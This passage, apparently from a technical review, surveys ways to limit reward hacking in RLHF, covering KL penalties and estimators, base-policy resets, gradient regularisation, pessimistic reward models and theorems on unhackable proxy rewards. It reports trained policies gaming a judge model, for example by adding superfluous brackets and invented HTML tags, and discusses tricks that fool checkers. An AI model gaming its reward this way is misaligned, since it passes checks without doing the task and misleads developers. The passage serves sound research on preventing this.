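Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resetting the base policy differs in practice from keeping it fixed with a smaller beta. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. One run reset the base policy every 200 steps with a beta of 0.3, and the other kept it fixed with a beta of 0.06. In theory, the two policies should have been similar after 1,200 steps. Their proxy rewards were similar, but the run with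 resets had a clearly higher true reward.

The table shows how often the larger reward model scored each trained model's summaries higher than the reference summaries. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| DPO, fixed base | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
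| DPO, resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |
| GRPO, fixed base | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

With GRPO, resets helped three of the four models a lot but made no real difference to the largest Qwen model. Ackermann and colleagues also compared runs of the smallest Pythia model at the same KL from the starting model, and no fixed penalty strength (beta) did as well as resetting. Lowering beta in steps during training, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as the run with resets, worked better than keeping it constant but not as well as resetting.

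Their explanation is that long rounds lead training to regions where small changes to the policy's parameters barely affect the proxy reward, and where the reward model is more accurate. In one run they tracked, the gradients and the reward model's error on the policy's current answers both shrank after the proxy reward had levelled off in each round, so the next round began where the reward model was more reliable. They treat this as an indirect form of gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients. Their supporting theory assumes continuous actions, so for language models the evidence is mainly experimental.

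The advantage of resets over a fixed base didn't carry over reliably to a second task, in which Qwen models followed general instructions and GPT-4.1-nano judged the answers. Resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a fixed base with the smallest model, 27.1% against 27.6% with the middle one, and 49.2% against 52.8% with the largest. In two more runs of the whole process with the middle model, resets scored lower once and higher once.

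Results for preference optimisation are mixed too. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes several methods with a moving base policy and reports that moving it worked better than keeping it fixed in one of them, M-DPO. In Ackermann and colleagues' table, resets changed DPO's results by less than two percentage points in either direction. They suggest that resets help by steering the policy away from places where the reward model is wrong, and DPO has no separate reward model.

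Resetting the base policy also weakens protection. A limit in each round applies only to the distance from the latest base policy, and because KL doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the sum of the divergences from each round doesn't bound the total divergence from the original policy. Even with a cap on the density ratio, the total change allowed grows quickly. If each of six rounds can make an output at most three times as likely, the final policy can produce it up to 729 times as often as the original. Developers who want the higher reward but also a limit relative to the original policy can keep a frozen copy of it, measure the divergence from that copy throughout training, and stop when it reaches the limit.

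## Setting the strength, and training without a penalty

After choosing a divergence and a base policy, developers have to find beta, the penalty strength, by experiment. The strengths in the theorems depend on quantities that developers usually can't measure, such as the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. Values from other projects also transfer poorly, because doubling every reward changes the optimal policy exactly as halving beta does.

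### Tuning against a held-out score

The experiment needs a measure that is closer to the true reward than the proxy is, such as human comparisons, a much larger reward model or an exact check of final answers. Training must never use this measure. A reasonable procedure is then:

1. Train at several strengths, each about three times the last, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and include a run with no penalty.
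2. At regular intervals, record the proxy reward, the held-out score and the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the base policy, added up over whole outputs.
3. Discard any checkpoint that exceeds the KL budget, if there is one.
4. Pick the remaining checkpoint with the highest held-out score.
5. Score that checkpoint again on new prompts.

The average KL can be low even when a few outputs are extreme. If 99% of answers have a log ratio of 1 nat and the other 1% have a log ratio of 300 nats, the average is only about 4 nats, so it helps to record the largest values too.

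The final check guards against choosing a run that scored well by luck. With 500 comparisons per run, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. If seven runs are equally good, the one with the highest measured win rate will look about 3 points better than it is.

The procedure compares checkpoints from throughout each run, because Gao and colleagues found that a weakly penalised run stopped early may do as well as a strongly penalised one.

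### One update of an adaptive beta

Instead of fixing beta, a developer can set a target KL and let a controller adjust beta, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Their controller works out how far the measured KL is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2:

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{measured}}-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{\text{new}}=\beta\,(1+0.1\,e)$$

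Suppose the target KL is 6 nats, the KL measured on the latest batch is 9 nats and beta is 0.100. The measured KL exceeds the target by a fraction of 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so beta rises by 2% to 0.102. If the measured KL had been 6.6 nats, beta would have risen by 1% to 0.101.

Small steps keep noisy measurements from disturbing beta, but they also make the controller slow. Doubling beta takes about 35 updates, and a tenfold rise takes about 116. A policy that suddenly finds a hack can exceed the target for a long time, so enforcing a firm limit also requires stopping the run when it reaches that limit. The developer still has to tune a number, but it is now the target instead of beta.

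### How a wrong setting shows

If beta is too high, the policy stays close to the base policy and neither the proxy reward nor the held-out score improves. If it is too low, the proxy reward keeps rising while the held-out score falls.

Ackermann and colleagues give an example of the second pattern. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Without regularisation, the judge's scores rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems peaked early and then fell, so a developer who chose a checkpoint by the judge's scores alone would have kept one of the worst. The policy had learned to raise its scores by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags.

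If the held-out score collapses at every strength, the fault may be in the code that computes the penalty.

### Estimating KL from samples

Developers commonly use two estimators of the KL divergence. For a sampled token $y$, they are

$$K_1=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},\qquad K_3=\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}-1-\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence. The extra terms in K3 cancel on average because the ratio $\pi_0/\pi$ averages 1 under the trained policy. K3 is never negative, and it varies much less than K1 when the two policies are close. If the base policy is a fair coin and the trained policy lands heads 60% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.020 nats, and the standard deviation of a single estimate is 0.199 for K1 and 0.0055 for K3. At 90% heads, both standard deviations are about 0.67.

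An accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a correct update. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out what happens when developers put each estimator in one of two places:

- In the reward, the code treats the estimate as a fixed number and subtracts beta times that number from the reward. The update then makes outputs with high estimates less likely.
- In the loss, the code differentiates the estimate itself with respect to the model's parameters, but takes the sampled outputs as given.

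The true gradient of the KL divergence has both parts, because changing the parameters changes both the estimate for each output and how often each output occurs. For K1, the part from the loss averages zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, while the other three combinations give an incorrect one.

The table shows how much the penalties differ in the coin example. It gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the log-odds of heads. A positive value means the penalty pulls the policy back towards the fair coin.

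| Estimator and place | Gradient at 60% heads | Gradient at 90% heads | What the update reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.198 | Reverse KL |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 | Forward KL |

K1 in the loss adds noise but does not hold the policy near the base policy, whatever the value of beta. K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the base policy. At 90% heads, its estimate is 0.14 for heads and 2.39 for tails, so it penalises tails more heavily, even though the policy should produce tails more often. Adding either estimator in both places restores the correct gradient. For K3, the two rows sum to −0.202 + 0.400 = 0.198.

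### Which versions trained stably

Shah and colleagues tested the four combinations on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with beta set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

With K1 in the loss, training became unstable at two of the four strengths for Qwen and three of the four for Llama. With four updates on each batch of samples instead of one, Qwen collapsed at every strength. With K3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every strength for both models. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

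Of the stable versions, K1 in the reward gave better results. At beta = 0.05, its relative improvement in mathematics accuracy over K3 in the loss averaged 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama. On university-level science questions, which the training data didn't cover, the improvement was 19% for Qwen and 4% for Llama.

The correct gradient may not explain the whole difference. At 90% heads and the same beta, K3 in the loss pulls the coin back twice as hard as K1 in the reward. Lower values of beta gave higher accuracy with both versions, so K3 in the loss may have done worse partly because it was the stronger penalty. Comparing the two at equal KL would help settle this.

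The difference also matters for robustness. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, popularised using K3 in the loss. Its users are in effect penalising forward KL at each token, even when the formula in their papers is reverse KL. Forward KL hardly restrains outputs that the base policy almost never produces. Shah and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks with checkable answers, so their experiments don't show whether this weaker restraint leads to more reward hacking. Developers who chose reverse KL for its stronger protection should still check which penalty their code applies.

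### Recipes that drop the penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now train without a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues report that the teams behind the open models GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed it for tasks with rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer, while the Kimi team kept it to stabilise training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, also omits it. Ackermann and colleagues explain that the penalty slows training, may not improve the result and stops the policy from changing as much as developers want.

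Their GSM8K experiments suggest that these reasons hold when the reward is hard to exploit. With a rule-based reward for correct answers and correct formatting, the 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. The penalty made almost no difference for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which reached 72.9% without it and 72.4% with it.

With a language model as the judge, training without a penalty cut the larger model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with one raised it to 55.5%. The penalty helped the smaller model less, which reached 24.2% with it and 20.7% without. A developer therefore takes a large risk by copying a penalty-free recipe from a task with a reliable checker to one with a learned judge.

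A penalty can also help for reasons unrelated to reward errors. To save time, large training runs often generate samples with an older version of the policy while the current version is still updating. In Shah and colleagues' experiments with samples generated this way, training was unstable without a penalty, but adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss kept it stable, with a beta of only 0.005.

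### How close reinforcement learning stays by itself

Training without a penalty doesn't necessarily take a policy far from where it started. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Because settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting.

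Reinforcement learning improved the new skills with almost no loss on older ones. For the language model, six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks measured this loss. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new tasks but caused much larger losses on older skills. In mathematics, even its small gains came with a sharp loss on those skills.

To find out why, they built a small task that many policies can solve perfectly. A network labels handwritten digits, and any even label counts as correct for an even digit. They measured how much the network forgot about classifying pictures of clothes. The forward KL divergence from the starting network, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, whichever training method they used. Reverse KL was nearly as good, at 0.93, while measures of how far the weights moved reached at most 0.58. For the language models, the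 R² for forward KL was 0.71.

The researchers also separated the effect of closeness on forgetting from that of the algorithm. They worked out which perfect labelling of the digits was closest to the starting network, then used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on the policy's own samples, so it mostly reweights answers the policy already gives. Suppose a policy gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers 60% of the time. Keeping only its correct samples produces a policy that gives A 75% of the time and B 25%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, the least possible for a policy that is always correct. Fine-tuning on examples that all use B would also make the policy always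 correct, but with a divergence of 2.30 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for rewards of 0 or 1 and under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient training converges to the closest policy with full reward. The proof requires the policy class to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Classes of neural network policies generally aren't convex. The proof also assumes that training repeatedly filters the policy's samples and refits the policy to them. If the policy had one adjustable score per answer, an ordinary gradient step would instead raise A's probability by a larger proportion than B's, so A's share would drift above 75%. The theorem is therefore best read as an idealised explanation of the experimental results.

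### Why closeness doesn't rule out hacking

The same arithmetic applies when the reward is wrong. Suppose B is a trick that fools the checker. The closest policy with full proxy reward uses the trick 25% of the time, up from 10% at the start. If the checker scores the trick slightly higher than the honest answer, the only policy with the highest score uses the trick every time, and it is just 2.30 nats from the start. So although staying close to the start explains why reinforcement learning forgets less, it doesn't by itself show that reinforcement learning hacks the reward less. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't measure reward hacking.

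Research on individual tokens also shows that a small change can have a large effect. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B's next-token probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, given the same context. After training with DAPO, the probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of token positions. With SimpleRL, a more constrained recipe, the figure was over 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions.

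The few changes accounted for nearly all of the improvement. The team had the original model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but used the trained model's next token wherever the two disagreed strongly. They also did the reverse, putting the original model's tokens into the trained model's solutions. The table shows how many tokens they had to replace for each model to roughly match the other's accuracy.

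| Training and direction | Tokens replaced per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, trained tokens into original | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL, original tokens into trained | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO, trained tokens into original | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO, original tokens into trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

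If a few dozen tokens can triple a model's accuracy, a few dozen could presumably also be enough to produce a hack. *Sparse but Critical* measures change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which could miss a rare hack altogether. Raising a token's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a divergence of about 0.0035 nats, which counts as almost no change.

### Penalising steep gradients

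Another approach is to deal with the reward's errors directly and leave the policy free to move. Ackermann and colleagues penalise the size of the gradient:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the policy's parameters, $J$ is the average proxy reward and $\gamma$ is the strength. The penalty favours flat regions, which resetting the base policy seemed to reach indirectly. If two points have the same proxy reward but slopes of 10 and 1, their penalties at $\gamma=0.01$ are 1 and 0.01.

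The argument for flat regions assumes that the true reward changes smoothly, so large differences in proxy reward between similar answers must be errors. If the proxy reward is flat around a policy, similar answers receive similar scores, so avoiding steep regions avoids at least this kind of error.

To compute the penalty's effect, the algorithm takes the gradient, moves the parameters a tiny distance along it, takes the gradient again and compares the two. Both gradients use the same sampled answers, so the penalty adds little computing time. In one experiment, an update took 0.15 seconds instead of 0.06, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

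In the instruction-following task from the last section, Qwen models of three sizes trained with gradient regularisation won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of their comparisons, which is 1.6, 1.6 and 6.4 percentage points more than with a KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately. On GSM8K, gradient regularisation beat both the KL penalty and no penalty in every case. The smaller and larger models trained with it reached 56.2% and 75.7% with the rule-based reward, and 41.0% and 67.8% with the judge.

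These are good results, but the largest model had only 3 billion parameters. The theory also assumes that the true reward is smooth, whereas in mathematics changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. And the method can't detect errors that are flat, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. If a reward model gives every long answer the same undeserved bonus, the proxy reward is no steeper among long answers than elsewhere, and gradient regularisation could even favour that region.

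### Making the reward model pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, correct the reward model before training the policy. They start with an ordinary reward model and repeat two steps:

1. Draw 64 answers from the base policy and select the one that the reward model scores highest.
2. Lower the selected answer's score relative to a reference answer, while keeping the reward model's predictions consistent with the human comparisons it learned from.

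Suppose the reward model overrates flattery. Xu and colleagues' method keeps lowering the scores of flattering answers while they are still being selected, until the human comparisons no longer support a reduction. A KL penalty is also a form of pessimism about the reward, as the worst-case analysis showed, but it depends only on how likely the base policy is to give an answer. Their method can leave an unusual answer's score high if the comparisons support it.

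A 1-billion-parameter model was trained with PPO to summarise Reddit posts, and a 32-billion-parameter model compared its summaries with human-written ones. The table shows the win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With a KL penalty | Without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

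The pessimistic reward model prevented the collapse without a KL penalty, and adding one made the results worse. The policy reached a KL divergence of 114 nats and still produced good summaries, so a large divergence isn't in itself evidence of hacking. The method beat ordinary PPO with a KL penalty by only 0.6 percentage points on summarisation. Its advantage was larger on a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3% against 91.8%.

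Xu and colleagues prove that choosing the best of n answers with the pessimistic reward model does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the reward models that training could produce, and it doesn't apply to PPO. Choosing the best of 64 answers moves a policy only 3.2 nats, so the PPO policy went far beyond the optimisation that the reward model was trained to withstand. PPO still worked in this experiment, but a stronger optimiser might find errors that didn't show up in the 64 samples.

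### Bounding the score

With an S-shaped reward like the one Fu and colleagues used, the policy gains less and less from raising the score. In the standard form of the function, raising the score from the reference answer's level to one point above it adds 0.23 to the shaped reward, while raising it from five points above to six adds only 0.004. The win rates reported earlier don't show whether an S-shaped reward would beat a well-tuned KL penalty.

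The judge in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment could only give scores from 1 to 5, but the policy still learned to exploit it. If a hack receives the highest possible score, shaping that preserves the order of the scores will still rank it highest. Shaping is most useful against hacks that depend on extreme scores.

### When a conservative start comes before online training

Developers sometimes train a policy on existing preference data with a strong penalty, then continue with reinforcement learning against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strongly penalised first stage increases hacking in the second, though one might expect a decrease.

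They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO at beta values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version further on GSM8K, with the average score of three small reward models as the proxy and exact accuracy as the true reward. To measure hacking, they added up the amount by which growth in the proxy reward exceeded growth in accuracy during this second stage. The totals were 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 respectively, so starting from the most conservative model, the one with the highest beta, appeared to lead to the most hacking.

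The evidence is weak because it comes from only three runs with one family of models, and the second-stage penalty also depended on the first-stage beta, so the runs differed in two ways. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high beta makes the policy less varied, but the policy's measured entropy was almost the same at all three values of beta. Their proof shows that entropy rises with beta, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support.

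A more serious problem is that the measure of hacking can miss hacking in a run that starts with no correct answers. Sahoo and colleagues divide accuracy by its value at the start of the second stage, plus a constant of about one ten-millionth to avoid dividing by zero. In the low-beta run, the gap between proxy and accuracy reached about −3 million, which is the value the formula gives if the first batch had no correct answers and a later one had about 36% correct. Negative gaps count as zero, so a run that started this way would register almost no hacking whenever it got any answers right. The low total for that run may therefore be an artefact.

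The idea is still worth a better test, because the first-stage penalty can't account for errors in a reward model used only in the second stage. Until then, developers should tune the second stage separately, against its own held-out score.

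## Treating the policy class as a regulariser

The remaining choice in the regularised objective is the policy class $\Pi$. A designer can shrink it by using a smaller network, training fewer parameters, or restricting the policy to approved actions. A bad policy outside the class needs no penalty, because training can't produce it.

Of the four kinds of robustness, correct ranking depends most directly on the policy class. Two rewards are unhackable over a class if they never rank two of its policies in strictly opposite orders. This definition allows ties, so a proxy that scores every policy equally is unhackable with any true reward, though it is useless. Skalse and colleagues call such a reward *trivial*, and call two rewards *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the class the same way. They asked when two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable without being equivalent.

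### Why correct ranking is so demanding

Suppose a model can give a poor, fair or good reply, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 3. The proxy rewards are 0, 2 and 3, so the proxy ranks the replies correctly but overrates the fair one. A policy that always gives the fair reply has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 2. A policy that gives the poor or the good reply with equal probability averages 1.5 on both, so it is better than the first policy under the true reward but worse under the proxy.

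The same problem arises between policies that hardly differ. Moving one percentage point of probability from the poor reply and one from the good reply to the fair reply raises the proxy reward by 0.01 and lowers the true reward by 0.01. The effect is the same for any starting policy that gives the poor and good replies at least one percentage point each, because total reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure.

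Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises this to tasks with finitely many states and actions. A class *contains an open set* if it includes some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in the action probabilities. Over any such class, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The proof has three steps:

1. Pick a policy inside the open set. Nearby policies all have different occupancy measures, and these fill a small region around the chosen policy's own.
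2. The occupancies that tie with the chosen policy form a flat surface under each reward. If the two surfaces differed, some nearby policy would be better under one reward and worse under the other. The surfaces of an unhackable pair must therefore coincide.
3. By linearity, if two policies anywhere in the class tie, so do two policies inside the region whose occupancies differ in the same direction. The two rewards therefore have the same ties throughout the class, and an unhackable pair with the same ties must rank all policies alike.

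For a single decision, equivalence over all policies means that the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant, so an approximately correct proxy isn't enough.

The theorem still applies if a designer considers only the policies that training is likely to reach, whether those are the policies whose reward is within some fixed amount of the best possible or the policies that choose one action at least 99% of the time in every state. Both sets contain an open set.

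Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of proxy and true rewards as hackable even if training would never find the misranked policies. Their example is a dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change, which would earn a low proxy reward and a high true reward. If a pair is hackable, optimising the proxy could lower the true reward but will not necessarily do so.

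### Why a KL limit does not secure it

If the base policy gives every action some probability, the set of policies within any positive KL limit contains an open set. This is because the divergence is zero at the base policy and changes continuously around it, so every small enough change stays within the limit. The theorem therefore applies however strict the limit is. Suppose the base policy gives the poor, fair and good replies equal probability. The bad exchange above moves the policy only 0.0009 nats, so a limit of 0.001 nats still allows it. The sets of policies allowed by chi-squared limits and by density-ratio caps above 1 also contain open sets.

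A strict limit keeps the loss small. If true rewards span a range of 3, a policy within 0.001 nats of the base earns at most about 0.07 less than the base. That may satisfy a designer who can tolerate small losses, but it doesn't guarantee correct ranking.

Zeros in the base policy can make a pair of rewards unhackable, which a distance limit can't do. If the base policy never gives the good reply, every policy with finite divergence from it mixes only the poor and fair replies. Both rewards then rise with the share of fair replies, so the pair is unhackable. However, the designer can no longer get the good reply, which is the best one.

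### Models with few parameters

A network doesn't have a separate parameter for every action in every state. The space of all policies has one dimension per state for each action beyond the first. For a language model with 50,000 possible tokens, contexts of exactly three tokens already give about 6 × 10^18 dimensions. The policies that a network with a trillion parameters can represent form a set with at most a trillion dimensions. This set contains no open subset of the full space, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply to it.

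That gives little reassurance, because *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses gradients to prove a more general version of Theorem 1, and part of its argument also applies to networks. If a small change to a policy raises one reward and lowers the other, the class contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. This also holds when the change is to a network's parameters.

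An imperfect proxy will almost always be hackable over a class of smoothly adjustable networks, even if the networks are small. Suppose a network has two parameters. Raising the first by one unit adds 2 to the proxy and 1 to the true reward, and raising the second by one unit adds 1 to the proxy and 2 to the true reward. Raising the first while lowering the second by the same small amount raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Such a change exists wherever the gradients of the proxy and the true reward are both non-zero and don't point in exactly the same direction.

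Training follows the proxy's gradient, though, rather than making arbitrary changes. A small step along that gradient raises the first parameter twice as much as the second, and here it also raises the true reward. Such a step lowers the true reward only when the angle between the two gradients exceeds 90 degrees, so hackability is a poor predictor of what the next training step will do.

Some infinite classes without an open set do have interesting unhackable pairs. The medical assistant's true reward was 1 for a useful answer, 0 for a vague one and −10 for a harmful one, and its proxy counted only useful answers. If the assistant can either always be useful or mix vague and harmful answers in any proportion, every mixture has a proxy reward of zero, below the useful policy's, so the proxy never reverses the true order. The proxy can reverse it if the assistant can instead mix useful answers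 with either vague or harmful ones, but not both. A policy that is useful half the time and harmful half the time then has a higher proxy reward than one that is useful 20% of the time and otherwise vague, but its true reward is −4.5 instead of 0.2. Skalse and colleagues give a similar pair of examples but no general rule for classes of this kind.

### Which policies remain

For finite policy classes, Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that for any true reward, some non-trivial reward is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite and stopping at the first tie between policies that the true reward ranks differently. Every comparison between policies must become a tie before it reverses, so the reward at this point has lost a distinction without reversing any.

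In 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* added the missing condition that the occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. For a robot that can clean the attic never, half the time or always, any reward that makes two of these policies tie makes all three tie. The first tie therefore already produces a trivial reward, as it does in any class with only two policies. The correction excludes only special cases like these and leaves the main result intact.

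The theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may still be hackable. The cleaning robot example shows how much this depends on the policy class. The robot's proxy counts only the attic (A), not the bedroom (B) or the kitchen (C).

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| AB | 2 | 1 |
| BC | 2 | 0 |
| ABC | 3 | 1 |

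Suppose the robot always follows the same route, from the attic to the bedroom to the kitchen, and can stop at any point. Its policy class is {none, A, AB, ABC}. The proxy never falls as the true reward rises, so the pair is unhackable. Now suppose the robot must clean the bedroom and kitchen together or not at all. Its policy class is {none, A, BC, ABC}, which also has four policies with true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. But A has a higher proxy reward than BC despite its lower true reward, so the pair is hackable.

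The two rewards rank only one of the 28 pairs of the robot's eight policies in opposite orders, namely A and BC. The proxy is unhackable over the seven policies that remain when only BC is removed, but it is hackable over the two-policy class {A, BC}. The number of policies in a class therefore doesn't determine whether the proxy is hackable over it.

The size of the class does affect the odds if nobody knows which policies are dangerous. A random choice of six of the eight policies includes both A and BC 54% of the time, compared with 21% for a random four and 4% for a random two. But a network's architecture doesn't remove policies at random, so these odds may not apply to networks.

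Even in the safe class, the proxy scores A, AB and ABC equally, so a robot that maximises it may stop after the attic and earn one of the three true points. The result also assumes that the robot doesn't randomise. If it can toss a coin and then clean either everything or nothing, it averages 1.5 true points and 0.5 proxy points. Switching to always cleaning only the attic raises the proxy score to 1 but lowers the true score to 1, so the pair is hackable again. Language models usually sample their outputs, so a short list of deterministic policies describes them badly.

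Even a class of two policies can be useful if it contains the right ones. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repeatedly train a policy on a proxy, ask for comparisons between its behaviour and a base policy's, and learn a correction to the proxy. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, the corrected proxy and the true reward are unhackable over the class containing only the trained policy and the base policy. In practice, this means the trained policy is at least as good as the base policy.

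The proof needs strong assumptions about the comparisons, which must be free of error, reflect how far each behaviour falls short of the best one, and cover every pair of behaviours the two policies can produce. The trained policies still beat the base policy in all four simulations (a pandemic, glucose control, traffic and a gridworld), where the comparisons contained noise. Further training on the corrected proxy produces new policies, which a guarantee about two policies doesn't cover. This training maintained or improved the results in the traffic and pandemic simulators, but eventually made them worse in the glucose simulator.

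### Errors in a world model

Some agents plan using a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the outcomes of actions. Even with a perfect reward function, such an agent can choose badly if these predictions are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two world models *exploitable* over a policy class if, under the same reward, they rank two policies in that class in opposite orders.

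Total reward is linear in the rewards but not in the probabilities of moving between states, so Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over. The gradient argument still works. In a finite task, total reward is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so its values in a small region determine its values everywhere. If the gradients under two world models point the same way throughout such a region, the models must rank all policies alike. If the gradient directions differ anywhere in the region, some small change to the policy helps under one model and hurts under the other. So over any policy class that contains an open set, two non-trivial world models are exploitable unless they are equivalent.

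For finite classes, nobody has found a counterpart to Theorem 2. The paper gives a task with two states and two actions, where the agent earns a point for taking the first action in the first state or the second action in the second. The class has three policies. One earns a point at every step, one never does, and one always takes the first action, so it earns a point only in the first state. Under every world model, the third policy ranks strictly between the other two, so all world models rank the three policies alike and no unhackable-but-different pair can exist. This class is harmless, since no error in the world model can mislead the agent about which policy is better. But it shows that Theorem 2's conditions don't guarantee that a world model can be wrong about the ranking without reversing it, and the paper leaves open whether other conditions would.

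What the paper offers instead is a limit on planning distance that works for every policy class. Call two models $\varepsilon$-unexploitable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders with both differences greater than $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the two models' predictions of the next state. The models are $\varepsilon$-unexploitable if the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$ for a discount factor $\gamma$, is at most

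$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

If predictions are off by at most 0.01 and the designer tolerates reversals of up to 1 point, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the world model a hundred times more accurate extends it only to 101 steps. In either case, any longer horizon is unsafe for some pair of models whose predictions differ by that much, so a designer who plans further ahead needs either a better model or some knowledge of its errors.

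### Counting the policies

A small class offers another kind of protection, which does depend on the number of policies. Suppose a developer measures the proxy value of each of $N$ policies and picks the highest. Each measured value is the true value plus an error, and the errors are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner is likely to have a positive error, since being overrated helps a policy win. Its expected error is at most that of the most overrated policy. Writing $e_i$ for the error of policy $i$, for any positive $t$ we have

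$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i e_i]}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t\max_i e_i}\big]\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\,t e_i}\big]\;=\;N e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step uses the fact that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The second replaces the largest of $N$ positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$$

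For $N=2^{20}$, or about a million policies, the bound is 5.3σ, and the largest error actually averages about 4.9σ. The winner's expected true value is also at most 5.3σ below that of the best policy in the class. Halving the bound requires cutting the class from about a million policies to 32.

The number $\log N$ is also a KL divergence. A developer who starts with no preference among the $N$ policies and then picks one has moved $\log N$ nats from the uniform distribution, which is 13.9 nats here. The bound is the earlier Gaussian square-root bound applied to a choice of policy.

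This KL is between distributions over policies, and it can differ greatly from the KL between the policies' outputs. Choosing between a policy that always deletes the backup and one that never does gives a KL of only 0.69 nats, although their outputs have infinite divergence from each other. If the outputs of a million policies were all within 0.01 nats of the base policy's, choosing one of those policies would still give a KL of 13.8 nats.

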